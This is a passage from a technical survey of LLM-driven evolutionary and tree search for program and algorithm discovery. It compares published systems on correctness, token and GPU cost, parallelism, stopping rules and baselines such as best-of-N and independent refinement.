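*EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) chooses between two searches for writing Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. One is a tree search that adds three children per expansion. The other, Idea-Guided Refinement, asks the model for 60 different design ideas and develops each one in its own chain of five programs. The chains never exchange programs. Each search generates 300 programs per problem.

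Hsin and colleagues conclude that the tree is better for making circuits correct and the chains are better for making them efficient. This table gives the percentage of problems solved, with 300 independent samples for comparison:

| Model and benchmark | Independent samples | Chains | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, VerilogEval v2 | 80.1 | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, RTLLM v2 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
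| GPT-OSS-120B, VerilogEval v2 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, RTLLM v2 | 76.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 |

The tree did better than the chains with Gemini 2.0 Flash but worse with GPT-OSS-120B. VerilogEval v2 has 156 problems and RTLLM v2 has 50, so each difference between the tree and the chains is only one or two problems. The results support using search instead of independent sampling at this budget, but they don't show that either search method is better for correctness. With only 15 programs per problem, however, GPT-OSS-120B solved more of VerilogEval v2 by independent sampling (92.9%) than with the tree (89.7%) or the chains (89.1%).

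For efficiency, Hsin and colleagues ran only the chains, using DeepSeek-R1 on six circuit designs. The chains improved most of the human-written designs. In the best case, a Huffman coder, the product of power, delay and area fell by 40%, from 25.6 million to 15.4 million. Hsin and colleagues call this a 66% reduction, but that is how much larger the old figure is than the new one.

Their argument for using chains on this task is plausible but untested, because there is no tree search on the same six designs to compare the chains with. Many different starting ideas make it less likely that every chain gets stuck on the same design. Each chain also makes small edits to one program, so the conversation with the model stays short and consistent, whereas a tree would have to keep track of many diverging versions.

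### A tree of complete solvers

Most of the systems above evolve one function inside a fixed program. A2DEPT evolves the whole solver and keeps every version in a tree, but it doesn't walk down from the root. Each round it chooses five parents. It first considers the newest programs, using a rule from simulated annealing, an optimization method that accepts some bad steps early on. A child that scores at least as high as its parent always becomes a parent itself. A worse child does so with probability

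exp((child's score − parent's score)/T)

where T is the temperature, which starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% per round. A child that scores 0.3 less than its parent has a 74% chance at the start and a 43% chance after 20 rounds. If the best score hasn't improved for three rounds, T rises by 0.2. When fewer than five programs pass, A2DEPT fills the remaining places by drawing from the whole tree, with better programs more likely.

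For crossover, A2DEPT favors partners from distant branches. It multiplies a score term by 1 − D/D_max, where D is the depth of the two programs' last common ancestor and D_max is the depth of the tree. In a tree ten levels deep, a partner that split off at level eight has a factor of 0.2, and one that split off at the root has 1. The score term uses the better program of the pair, so a weak partner is no less likely to be chosen than a moderately good one.

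Whole solvers crash more often than single functions, so after each edit A2DEPT lists the functions that the program calls but does not define, prompts the model to write them, and deletes unused functions.

Chen and colleagues report that A2DEPT beat the older systems on all four problems when those systems evolved one function inside a program that builds a solution step by step. But all four older systems beat A2DEPT on job-shop scheduling when they instead guided a local search with expert-designed moves, with gaps of 10.8% to 14.7% against A2DEPT's 19.0%. EoH also had a smaller gap than A2DEPT there, 17.5%, when writing whole solvers.

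Averaged over the four problems, most of A2DEPT's lead over the step-by-step versions comes from the freedom to write whole solvers. These are the average gaps with DeepSeek V3.2:

| System | One function in a step-by-step program | Whole solver |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 23.0% | not tested |
| EoH | 18.8% | 13.2% |
| ReEvo | 19.4% | 12.8% |
| MCTS-AHD | 19.2% | not tested |
| A2DEPT | tested on two problems | 10.9% |

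Letting EoH, which has no tree, write whole solvers closed about 70% of the distance between it and A2DEPT. When Chen and colleagues confined A2DEPT to a fixed step-by-step program, its gap was 16.2% on vehicle routing and 26.3% on job-shop scheduling, compared with 17.4% and 26.6% for the best older systems using that program. The rest of A2DEPT's components therefore added little.

Its selection rule also mattered less than the design suggests. Choosing parents at random raised the gap from 8.8% to 10.3% on vehicle routing and from 19.0% to 20.0% on scheduling. Both increases were smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were 2.6 and 4.2 points. Removing only the step that fills empty places with programs from the whole tree raised the gaps more, to 12.7% and 22.1%. This fits the argument for keeping old programs available, however parents are chosen.

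### Sharing findings across branches

*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns the tree into a graph to write complete machine-learning programs for Kaggle competitions. As in the pseudocode, each program has one parent, and scores travel up parent links. The graph adds reference links, which record the other programs whose content went into the prompt.

The system uses other programs only when progress stops. If a branch goes several steps without improving, the model first reviews that branch's recent attempts. Later in the search, it can also see the best programs from all branches. If the whole search stalls, the model combines the strongest lines of work into a new branch under the root.

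The backup step passes a reward up the tree instead of the program's score. A program gets −1 if it fails, 1 if it runs, and 2 if it also sets a new best score for its branch. The selection rule averages these rewards, so a branch's value reflects how often it improves, not how good its programs are. A weak branch where four of ten programs set a new best and the rest only ran averages 1.4, while the average for a strong branch that has stopped improving drifts toward 1.

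The system compensates for this by gradually replacing the tree walk with random draws from an elite set, weighted by 1/rank. Du and colleagues found that the effective number of branches in the search fell from 4.8 early in the run to 2.8 late in the run, while in ordinary tree search it stayed near 4.3 throughout.

On MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions, the system won medals in 65.3% of tasks in 12 hours, against 63.1% for the next best system in 24 hours. The two systems used different language models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the graph's effect. In an ablation on 22 of the tasks, the full system won medals on 18 and a version with ordinary tree search won medals on 15. That version removed both the reference links and the shift toward elite programs, so the ablation doesn't separate their effects. Du and colleagues also examined the mechanisms one at a time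 and found that reviewing a branch's own history mattered most. Plain tree search can also review a branch's history, as MCTS-AHD does with path reasoning, so sharing across branches was not the main source of the gain.

Another design uses separate node types for ideas, programs and mutations, so the search can choose between trying a new idea and adjusting existing code. Xu and Borrett (2026), in *Beyond AI as Assistants*, used this design to detect maps of the universe's matter that differ from the training simulations. The score rose during the search, but the result is preliminary and has no baseline.

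### Does the combination beat its parts?

Two choices define the hybrid. One is whether a tree rule picks the parents, and the other is whether prompts include programs from other branches. A test of the claim needs all four combinations, and published systems already exist for each:

| | Prompts stay within one line of programs | Prompts include other lines |
|---|---|---|
| No tree rule | EvolVE's chains | FunSearch, EoH, ReEvo |
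| Tree rule | EvolVE's tree, a single ERA search | MCTS-AHD, Evo-MCTS, A2DEPT, MLEvolve |

The useful comparisons are those within one system, because systems from different cells also differ in prompts, operators and often in the language model. EvolVE compares the two cells on the left and finds differences of one or two problems. A2DEPT with random parents comes close to comparing the two on the right, where the tree rule adds 1 to 1.5 points. MLEvolve compares the two in the bottom row and finds a gain of three medals in 22, partly due to the change in schedule. None of these tests covers all four cells, so none can show that the combination beats both parts.

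Two other changes had larger effects. Letting EoH write whole solvers cut its average gap by 5.7 points, and adding domain knowledge to Evo-MCTS's prompts doubled its score, though with large variation between runs. Pipeline builders should probably work on these before refining the selection rule. The tree is still useful as a record of every program and its ancestors, because path reasoning and the review of a branch's history both depend on it.

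A proper test would use the same model, prompts and evaluator in all four versions, give each the same number of tokens, and score the final programs on new data. It would also need many more runs than the usual three to five. With A2DEPT's standard deviation of 2.6 points on vehicle routing, it would need nearly 50 runs per version to detect a difference of 1.5 points four times out of five. This is affordable on small tasks. A knapsack run of MCTS-AHD cost about $0.30 and took three hours, so 200 runs (50 per version) would cost about $60 in model calls and take 25 days on one desktop computer, or one day on 25.

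## Spending the budget: parallel workers, model choice and stopping

The three-hour knapsack run of Zheng and colleagues took about 11 seconds per program, including the model's calls. Searches that train a machine-learning model for every candidate are far slower. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent working on one program at a time can test only 1 to 20 candidates a day on such heavy tasks. At 20 a day, 1,000 evaluations would take 50 days, and one MCTS-AHD expansion of six programs would take about seven hours. Searches this slow need more machines, while those with fast evaluators save mainly through shorter prompts and cheaper models.

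### Generations or a steady stream

Classical evolutionary search scores a whole generation of programs before selecting the next parents. In steady-state search, also called asynchronous search, each worker gets a new parent as soon as it finishes.

When running times vary, a steady-state search can test many more programs than a generational one, because a slow program delays one worker instead of a whole generation. Suppose eight workers run programs of which one in eight takes nine hours and the rest take one hour. If every generation contains one slow program, a generational search tests eight programs in nine hours. Programs take two hours on average, so eight workers in a steady-state search finish about four an hour, or 36 in nine hours. AIRA2, the system of Hambardzumyan and colleagues, uses steady-state search, with one GPU per worker and a limit of nine hours on any single run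 of code. The scheduler in *AGAR* (2026) also replaces each program as it finishes. Its median running times ranged from 269 seconds on the fastest task to 1,007 on the slowest.

Keeping workers busier may not speed up progress by the same factor. *FlashEvolve* (2026) overlaps the proposing and testing of programs, which kept the language model 3.4 times as busy as the synchronous framework GEPA did on local hardware and 2.9 times as busy through a commercial API. Over 30 minutes, however, the score improved only 1.43 times as fast. A likely reason is that overlapping steps often start from an older program while the test of its replacement is still running.

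Agents that edit files also need separate workspaces. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, gave each of four agents its own working copy of the code. Running them in parallel cut the longest run from about 70 hours to 20, with speedups of 3.2 to 3.9 times across runs. They estimated the one-agent times by adding up the four agents' working hours, so the speedups measure how busy the agents were rather than how fast the score rose.

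### Choosing parents while results are missing

UCT and ERA's rule are both deterministic, so if eight workers request a parent before any result comes back, all eight get the same program.

Game programs avoid this with provisional visits. The standard method, virtual loss, adds a fixed number of visits to every move on a path as soon as a worker starts down it, and *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) lists AlphaGo among its users. The method in *Watch the Unobserved* (2018) counts the playouts that have started but not finished and adds them to the visit counts. In the notation used earlier, the exploration bonus becomes

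λ·√(ln(N + O)/(n + o))

where O and o are the numbers of unfinished playouts below the parent and below the child.

These corrections work only if the bonus is large enough to change which program is chosen. In the earlier MCTS-AHD example with three children and λ = 0.1, eight provisional visits to the best child lower its value only from 1.06 to 1.05. The next-best child has a value of 0.72, so all eight workers would still extend the same program. In the four-program ERA example, program a leads program c by 1.24 to 1.02. Adding one provisional visit to the chosen program and its ancestors after each choice would send seven workers to a and one to c.

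Sending several workers to the same parent is less wasteful in program search than in a game, because each call to the model returns a different program. Hambardzumyan and colleagues consider this practice a benefit because it adds variety that the selection rule does not control. But programs generated from the same prompt are often nearly identical, so each worker should at least get a different operator.

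Random selection spreads workers across parents without bookkeeping. AIRA2 draws parents with probability proportional to (M − r + 1)⁵, where M is the number of programs and r is a program's rank. The top program gets 45% of the draws in a population of 10 and 6% in a population of 100.

Provisional visits do not supply the missing scores. *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) shows that unfinished playouts leave value estimates less informative than in a sequential search. In program search, a running candidate may be the new best, but no worker can build on it until its test ends. With eight workers, up to seven results are missing each time a worker chooses what to try next, which matters little in a tree of 500 programs but much more in one of 20.

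### One, four or eight GPUs

Hambardzumyan and colleagues repeated their Kaggle test of AIRA2 with fewer GPUs. The scores are again average percentile ranks, with standard errors of 3.4 to 3.9 points.

| GPUs | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Going from one GPU to four added 14 points at 24 hours, while going from four to eight added less than one point.

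Comparing runs at equal total GPU time tests whether parallel search uses its hardware better or only finishes sooner. Eight GPUs for three hours and one GPU for 24 hours both use 24 GPU-hours, and the eight led by 3.1 points. The lead grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute it to variety, since a single worker is more likely to get stuck near one solution. The workers also have to share their programs, because eight that always started from scratch leveled off at the single-GPU score. The evidence for better use of hardware is suggestive at most, because the standard error of a difference may be about 5 points, as in their comparison of operators, and even the largest lead could be chance. The comparison at 144 GPU-hours also needs a six-day run on one GPU, but the stated length of a run is 72 hours.

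To predict other combinations, Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula for the percentile rank P after t hours with N workers:

P = 100·g/(g + 1), with g = 0.973·log(2.631t + 1)·log(4.854N + 1)

The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but the numbers fit base 10. For eight workers and 24 hours, the two logarithms are 1.81 and 1.60, so g = 2.81 and the predicted P is 74, compared with an observed 71.8. For one worker, g = 1.35 and the predicted P is 57, compared with an observed 56.8. With natural logarithms, the predicted P for eight workers would be 94.

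The formula misses the flattening between four and eight GPUs. It predicts a four-point gain at 24 hours, but the observed gain was 0.6 points. It also implies that enough time or workers would bring any search close to the top of every leaderboard.

For a fixed budget of C GPU-hours, the formula gives the best number of workers as

N* = √(2.631·C/4.854)

rounded to a whole number. For 24 GPU-hours that is four workers for six hours, with a predicted rank of 61. Eight workers for three hours would reach 60, and one worker for 24 hours would reach 57. The exact split therefore matters little at this budget. Because N* grows with the square root of C, a budget four times as large calls for about twice as many workers, each running twice as long.

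These constants are for Gemini 3.0 Pro. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept the constant 4.854, refitted the other two on runs with one and two workers, and predicted the eight-worker results with a typical error of 3.6 points. A short calibration may be enough to forecast the score of a long run. It is less reliable for choosing how to divide the budget among workers. At 192 GPU-hours, the best number of workers under the refitted formula is four instead of ten, but at three hours the formula predicts a rank of 62 for eight workers, which actually reached 71.7.

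### What a run costs

The number of programs is a poor measure of how many tokens a search uses, because the tokens used per program vary by a factor of several hundred. Ishibashi and colleagues compared their system Vesper, which uses coding agents as its operators, with OpenEvolve, which makes one model call per program. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, and each run had a budget of 40 million tokens.

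In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave every search 600,000 tokens per problem and counted all calls, including those that produced no program. Their own search shows the model at most two earlier programs.

| Search | Model | Programs | Tokens per program | Model cost per run | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS-AHD | GPT-4o-mini | 1,000 | 1,200 | $0.30 | $0.0003 |
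| Xu and colleagues' search | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 15,000 | about $4 | $0.10 |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.2 | 1,671 | 24,000 | $107 | $0.06 |
| Vesper | GPT-5.1-codex-mini | 110 | 370,000 | $42 | $0.38 |
| Vesper | GPT-5.2-codex | 452 | 90,000 | $391 | $0.87 |

Small models still cost little in 2026. The three models in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) have list prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.47–0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 1.2 million tokens of the MCTS-AHD run would cost about $0.25. A model that reasons at length before answering would use many more output tokens.

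Context uses much of the token budget. In Xu and colleagues' version of ShinkaEvolve, archived programs fill almost half of each prompt, and the search tested only 27 programs within the 600,000 tokens, compared with 96 when programs were drawn independently. Asking for several programs per call can reduce this overhead because they share one prompt. *TurboEvolve* (2026) does this and tested 800 programs with about four million tokens of Gemini 3 Flash. Single-program calls with the same number of input tokens produced 169.

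Another remedy is prompt caching, in which the provider charges less for the start of a prompt if it matches an earlier one. For the three small models, cached input costs between 2% and 20% of the normal price. At 20%, caching 8,000 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt cuts the input cost by 64%. This works only if the changing text comes last, so *FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) puts fixed instructions first, then the best programs, then randomly drawn ones, and finally the feedback from the latest attempt.

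When programs train models, the hardware can cost more than the tokens. AIRA2 uses eight GPUs per competition, or 192 GPU-hours in a day. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $576, more than any run in the table.

### Cheap and expensive models

A stronger model helps more on some tasks than on others. Aygün and colleagues found only a modest improvement when they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a later test with 128 programs per search, moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the error of a flu forecast from 93.1 to 72.7, on a task where results usually vary by about one point. The same change raised the score on single-cell data integration from 0.655 to 0.664, which is within the usual variation of 0.01.

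Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the more expensive model gives better results per dollar, but the two models are close by their own figures. GPT-5.2-codex costs $9.77 per million tokens and GPT-5.1-codex-mini costs $1.05. The expensive model matched AlphaEvolve's result after about $38. The cheaper one reached a score of 2.63586 in a full $42 run, while the expensive one reached 2.63599 after $391. Each result comes from the better of two runs, on a problem where both models had almost reached the best known answer.

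They also conclude that developing fewer programs more carefully works better than producing many quick ones. OpenEvolve, using the same expensive model, tested 1,510 programs and scored only 2.541. But Vesper and OpenEvolve differ in much more than tokens per program, and Vesper runs that used more tokens per program did not score higher.

Using an expensive model and a cheap one together may be better than choosing one. In FrugalEvo, the cheap model first improves the starting program until its score stops rising, so that the first call to the expensive model starts from a better program. The expensive model then reads the history and proposes several strategies in a single call. The cheap model writes one trial program per strategy, ranks the strategies by score and refines the best one. It moves to the next strategy when several attempts in a row bring no improvement.

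Chen and colleagues tested the division of labor between an expensive model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a cheap one, GPT-5.6 Luna. They ran each version three times, at $2 per run.

| Models | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Terra plans, Luna writes code | 2.63599 | 0.778 |
| Luna for everything | 2.63457 | 0.749 |
| Terra for everything | 2.63228 | 0.685 |

Luna, the cheap model, beat Terra, the expensive one, on both tasks when each ran alone. On signal processing, Luna alone accounted for about two thirds of the mixture's lead over Terra. This seems to contradict Ishibashi and colleagues, but a $2 budget buys very few calls to an expensive model, while $391 buys plenty. For small budgets, the cheap model should write most of the code.

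### When to stop and when to restart

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget in the scarcest unit, such as programs, GPU-hours or dollars. FrugalEvo stops when the remaining money can't cover another call. Chen and colleagues also plot the best score so far against the money spent and measure the area under the curve, because two searches with the same final score may have reached it at very different costs. Plotting this curve for a few trial runs shows roughly when further spending is no longer worthwhile.

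Aygün and colleagues report that ERA's scores level off after 300 to 1,000 programs. Their searches ranged from 300 programs for a single forecasting dataset to 2,000 for COVID-19. Stopping at the first plateau is risky, because the step that lifted their best single-cell method appeared at attempt 429.

*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) replaces the fixed limit with a statistical test. In each round, the method compares the new program with the current best on the same test items. It uses the results to bet against the claim that further search is worthwhile, and the bet grows when improvements are too small or absent. Useful early rounds would shrink a single bet and delay stopping, so the method starts a new one every round. When the combined evidence passes a threshold, the search stops and returns the program it held just before the estimated start of the stall.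 A stricter threshold makes stopping too early less likely but lets a stalled search run longer.

Xu and colleagues use a patience rule inside a search. Each attempt produces up to six programs, but an attempt that starts from the best program so far ends after two programs without improvement. If it has not improved on the overall best, the next attempt is a restart, in which the model sees a one-line description of the best program and its score, but not its code, and is asked for a substantially different algorithm. 86% of restarts switched to another family of algorithms, compared with 66% of attempts that started from the best program. But neither the patience rule nor the restarts produced a clear gain in score at 600,000 tokens.

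In those runs, the search scored zero on one contest problem 9 times out of 18, because every attempt that built on the program ranked best started from one that passed no tests. Xu and colleagues then made a simple change, allowing attempts to build only on a program that had passed at least one test, and two of three runs ended with a valid program. A search should keep drafting from scratch until it has a program that passes at least one test.

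Restarting can also mean running the whole search again. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), ten identical greedy searches with a budget of 512 ended with very different scores. Some got stuck early and spent the rest of the budget modifying one program without improving it. If four runs in ten get stuck this way, three independent runs all get stuck only about 6% of the time, though each has a third of the budget.

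*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three search strategies on five tasks with many combinations of runs and iterations. The best way to split the budget between more runs and longer runs changed with the strategy, the task and the total budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. On another, the best number of iterations was well below common practice, and spending the budget on more runs would have given better results. Where evaluations are fast, a small pilot that varies both numbers is worthwhile. Where each takes hours, a pilot would use up much of the budget, and running two or three shorter searches is a reasonable way to avoid depending on a single run.

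## Checking that the search beats simpler methods

The budget for one long search can instead be split across several short ones, or across a very large number of searches that each write a single program. The last option, best-of-N, draws N programs from the same task description, scores them and keeps the best. It needs no stored history and no rule for selecting which earlier programs to build on, so a more elaborate pipeline is worth building only if it beats best-of-N.

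Comparing the search with best-of-N shows whether the model benefits from seeing earlier programs and their scores. A greedy hill-climber keeps one program, prompts the model to change it and accepts the change only if the score rises. If a tree or population search can't beat it, keeping other programs doesn't help. Independent refinement runs many short attempts, each of which starts from scratch and revises its own program a few times. If the search can't beat it, passing programs between attempts doesn't help. Parameter tuning uses a standard optimizer to adjust the constants in one good program, without calling the model. If the tuned program scores as well as the search's best program, the search may have improved only the constants, not the algorithm.

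### Matching tokens, money or evaluation time

Most published comparisons give best-of-N the same number of candidates as the search. This is usually unfair to best-of-N, because a refinement uses more tokens than a fresh draw. Suppose a refinement call reads 8,000 tokens (the task description, the parent program and several other stored programs), a fresh draw reads only a 1,000-token task description, and each writes 2,000 tokens. A refinement then uses 10,000 tokens and a fresh draw uses 3,000, so 100 refinements use about as many tokens as 333 fresh draws. If a fresh draw has a 1% chance of reaching some target score, 100 draws reach it 63% of the time and 333 draws 96% of the time.

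The fair number of draws depends on which resource the comparison holds equal. This table assumes that an output token costs four times as much as an input token and that each evaluation takes ten minutes.

| Cost held equal | Cost of 100 refinements | Fresh draws for the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 100 programs | 100 |
| Tokens | 1,000,000 tokens | 333 |
| Money | The price of 1,600,000 input tokens | 178 |
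| Evaluation time | 17 hours | 100 |

Comparing methods at equal token counts can therefore favor best-of-N. When Xu and colleagues allowed 600,000 tokens per problem, best-of-N cost $6.11 per problem on a ten-problem subset and their own search cost $4.40, because best-of-N uses a larger share of its tokens for output. When every program trains a model for an hour, evaluation is the largest expense, so comparing methods at equal numbers of candidates is close to fair.

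### Evolution against independent sampling

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how much the unit of comparison matters. They analyzed the logs of 600 runs by the evolutionary systems OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs. Each system ran 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 candidates per run and GPT-5 mini as the model. Three tasks came from computer systems (scheduling requests to a language model, planning a cheap data broadcast, and scheduling transactions). The other two were circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points whose smallest triangle is as large as possible. For the baseline, Oved and colleagues generated 8,000 programs per task, each independently and from the task description alone.

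An evolved candidate used between 15,600 and 38,600 tokens, and an independent one between 4,100 and 6,000. The ratio averaged 5.7, because an evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, and both grow during the run. Among the evolutionary systems, AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many tokens per candidate as OpenEvolve on the Heilbronn problem, so comparing them at equal numbers of candidates would favor AdaEvolve.

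The logs record the token count of every model call, so Oved and colleagues could compare the best scores at the same token budget, 28 to 48 million tokens depending on the task. The table gives evolution's score divided by independent sampling's, as a range over the three systems, so values above 1 favor evolution.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, equal candidates | GPT-5 mini, equal tokens | Second model, equal tokens |
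|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Data broadcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Request scheduling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini and the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of task and system. It led by 23–28% in three others, all on the Heilbronn problem. Sampling scored higher in the remaining pairing, OpenEvolve on data broadcast, but the difference was within the margin of error.

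Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of how the search budget is counted. Their figures support a weaker claim, because giving both methods equal tokens instead of equal numbers of candidates lowered the average ratio of evolution's score to sampling's only from 1.09 to 1.07. Evolution's lead was already small on four of the five tasks. Inspecting the programs led to the largest correction. AdaEvolve appeared to beat sampling on transaction scheduling by a factor of 5.06, but its winning program scheduled only three of 300 transactions. Excluding such programs reduced the ratio to 1.02.

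A small ratio can also reflect a large practical difference. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues report a best score of 2.636 for EvoX on circle packing with the same model and settings. A ratio of 1.04 therefore puts independent sampling near 2.53, which is far behind because recent systems differ on this problem only in the fourth decimal place.

Evolution's lead over sampling would probably grow in longer runs. The last doubling of the sampling budget improved sampling's score by less than 1.5% on every task except data broadcast, where the gain was 3.6%. The evolutionary runs were still improving at the end of the comparison, which covered only about a fifth of their logged tokens.

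Oved and colleagues attribute the GPT-5 mini results to the task. On the Heilbronn problem, editing a good program keeps producing improvements, while on the other four problems sampling a new program works almost as well. The Claude Haiku 4.5 results fit this explanation, but the Gemini 2.5 Flash results don't. With Gemini, evolution beat the baseline by more than 50% on data broadcast, where it had gained almost nothing with GPT-5 mini. A team therefore has to run the baseline with the model it plans to use.

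### Refinement without an archive

The three evolutionary systems all fill their prompts with stored programs. Xu and colleagues also tested searches with short prompts on 40 past contest problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark. These problems have no known exact solutions, so the goal is to find good heuristics. A search can use results from a few public test cases, but hidden cases determine the final score. Xu and colleagues ran each search three times per problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and recorded their predictions beforehand.

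They repeated the comparison on CO-Bench (a set of 36 combinatorial optimization problems), on ten contests held after the model's knowledge cutoff, and on ALE-Bench with two other models. Scoring rules differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Search | Programs per problem | ALE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | CO-Bench | New contests | ALE-Bench, GPT-5.2 | ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash |
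|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1426 | 84.8 | 75.2 | 1578 | 1843 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1402 | 85.4 | 62.1 | not run | not run |
| One long refinement chain | 36 | 1458 | 86.6 | 65.2 | 1523 | 1834 |
| AIDE | 47 | 1429 | 87.6 | 75.1 | 1480 | 1876 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 | 87.4 | 73.2 | 1656 | 1868 |
| Xu and colleagues' search | 41 | 1542 | 89.4 | 77.2 | 1635 | 1874 |

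On ALE-Bench with Claude, independent refinement beat best-of-N by 133 points and ShinkaEvolve by 158. Xu and colleagues' search, which restarts from the best program so far, beat them by 116 and 140. All four differences are statistically significant, but the difference between the two refinement methods is not, so passing the best program from one attempt to the next added no measurable gain.

Refinement works partly because the model can see which tests failed. When Xu and colleagues showed the model only a total score and the number of cases passed, independent refinement fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs in the next step, down from 52%. Final scores also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

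In a separate batch, AB-MCTS, which decides at each program whether to refine it or write a new one, did no better than independent refinement, scoring 41 points lower under a lenient scoring rule and one point lower under the official rules. About 40% of its programs were fresh drafts and its tree had a mean depth of 0.8, so it hardly used the tree at this budget. OpenEvolve scored about 200 points below independent refinement under both rules.

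The lead over best-of-N is less secure elsewhere. On CO-Bench and the new contests, Xu and colleagues' search led by margins too small to be statistically significant, and independent refinement scored below best-of-N on the new contests. With GPT-5.2, independent refinement beat best-of-N by 78 points, a significant difference. With Gemini 3 Flash, all five searches finished within 42 points of one another. The lead of Xu and colleagues' search over best-of-N on ALE-Bench also depends heavily on the ten problems they used during development, where it was 260 points, compared with 67 on the other 30.

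Both token-matched studies found that evolution with an archive was often little better than independent sampling. Xu and colleagues also found that refinement with short prompts can beat both. But their budget was tiny for an archive. ShinkaEvolve's archive has room for 40 programs, and it tested only 27. When Xu and colleagues doubled its tokens, it tested 47 programs and gained 54 points, but it still scored 108 points below their own search at the original budget under the lenient rule. ShinkaEvolve's higher token use per program therefore explains only part of its lower score, because it also improved less with each program it tested.

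### ERA against best-of-N

Aygün and colleagues compared ERA with best-of-N using five language models on two tasks. Higher scores are better for single-cell data integration, while flu forecasting is scored by error, so lower is better.

| Model | Integration, best-of-N | Integration, ERA | Flu error, best-of-N | Flu error, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | 106.55 | 93.07 |
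| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | 92.39 | 72.70 |

ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons, all except GPT-5 on data integration. Aygün and colleagues say GPT-5's first attempts there were already so good that the difference isn't important. This suggests that search helps less when a model's fresh drafts are strong.

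The number of independent draws is unclear. The table's caption gives N as 1,000, while the methods section gives 128 as the number of programs in an ERA search. If best-of-N drew 1,000 programs against ERA's 128, it tested nearly eight times as many and probably used more tokens, which would make ERA's result more impressive. If both tested 128, ERA used more tokens, though the ratio was probably well below the 5.7 that Oved and colleagues measured, because ERA's prompt contains only the task and one earlier program. Aygün and colleagues don't report token counts for this comparison.

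Each number is the best of three experiments on validation data, which favors whichever method varies more between experiments. Six of ERA's nine wins are clearly larger than the usual variation given earlier (0.01 and one point). These are the wins on both tasks with the two Gemini models and Mistral Medium. The two wins with Claude Sonnet 4.6 are within that variation. With GPT-5, ERA led by 3.5 points on flu forecasting, but GPT-5's results varied much more between experiments than those of the other models.

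Aygün and colleagues also compared ERA with parameter tuning. They used Optuna, a standard optimizer, to tune the published integration methods within ranges that experts had chosen, and ERA's programs still scored higher. But the number of trials was only five times the number of parameters, so a method with six parameters got 30, while each ERA search tested 500 programs. A stricter test would give the optimizer as many evaluations as the search.

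### Evolution with slow evaluations

In the Kaggle experiments with AIRA2, training models took most of the time, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave the versions with and without evolution the same eight GPUs for the same number of hours. In the version without evolution, eight agents wrote programs from scratch, each starting a new attempt with no memory of the previous one. The agents could still test and debug their own code, which makes this a stronger baseline than single-call best-of-N. The scores are again average percentile ranks.

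| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With evolution | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Difference | 5.2 | 7.8 | 10.8 |

The version without evolution gained 1.2 points between 24 and 72 hours, while the full system gained 4.2. The standard error of a difference may be about 5 points, as in the earlier AIRA2 comparisons, so the 24-hour gap could be due to chance, but the 72-hour gap probably isn't. The advantage of building on earlier programs grew with the budget, as it did in the study by Oved and colleagues.

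### Greedy climbing against trees and populations

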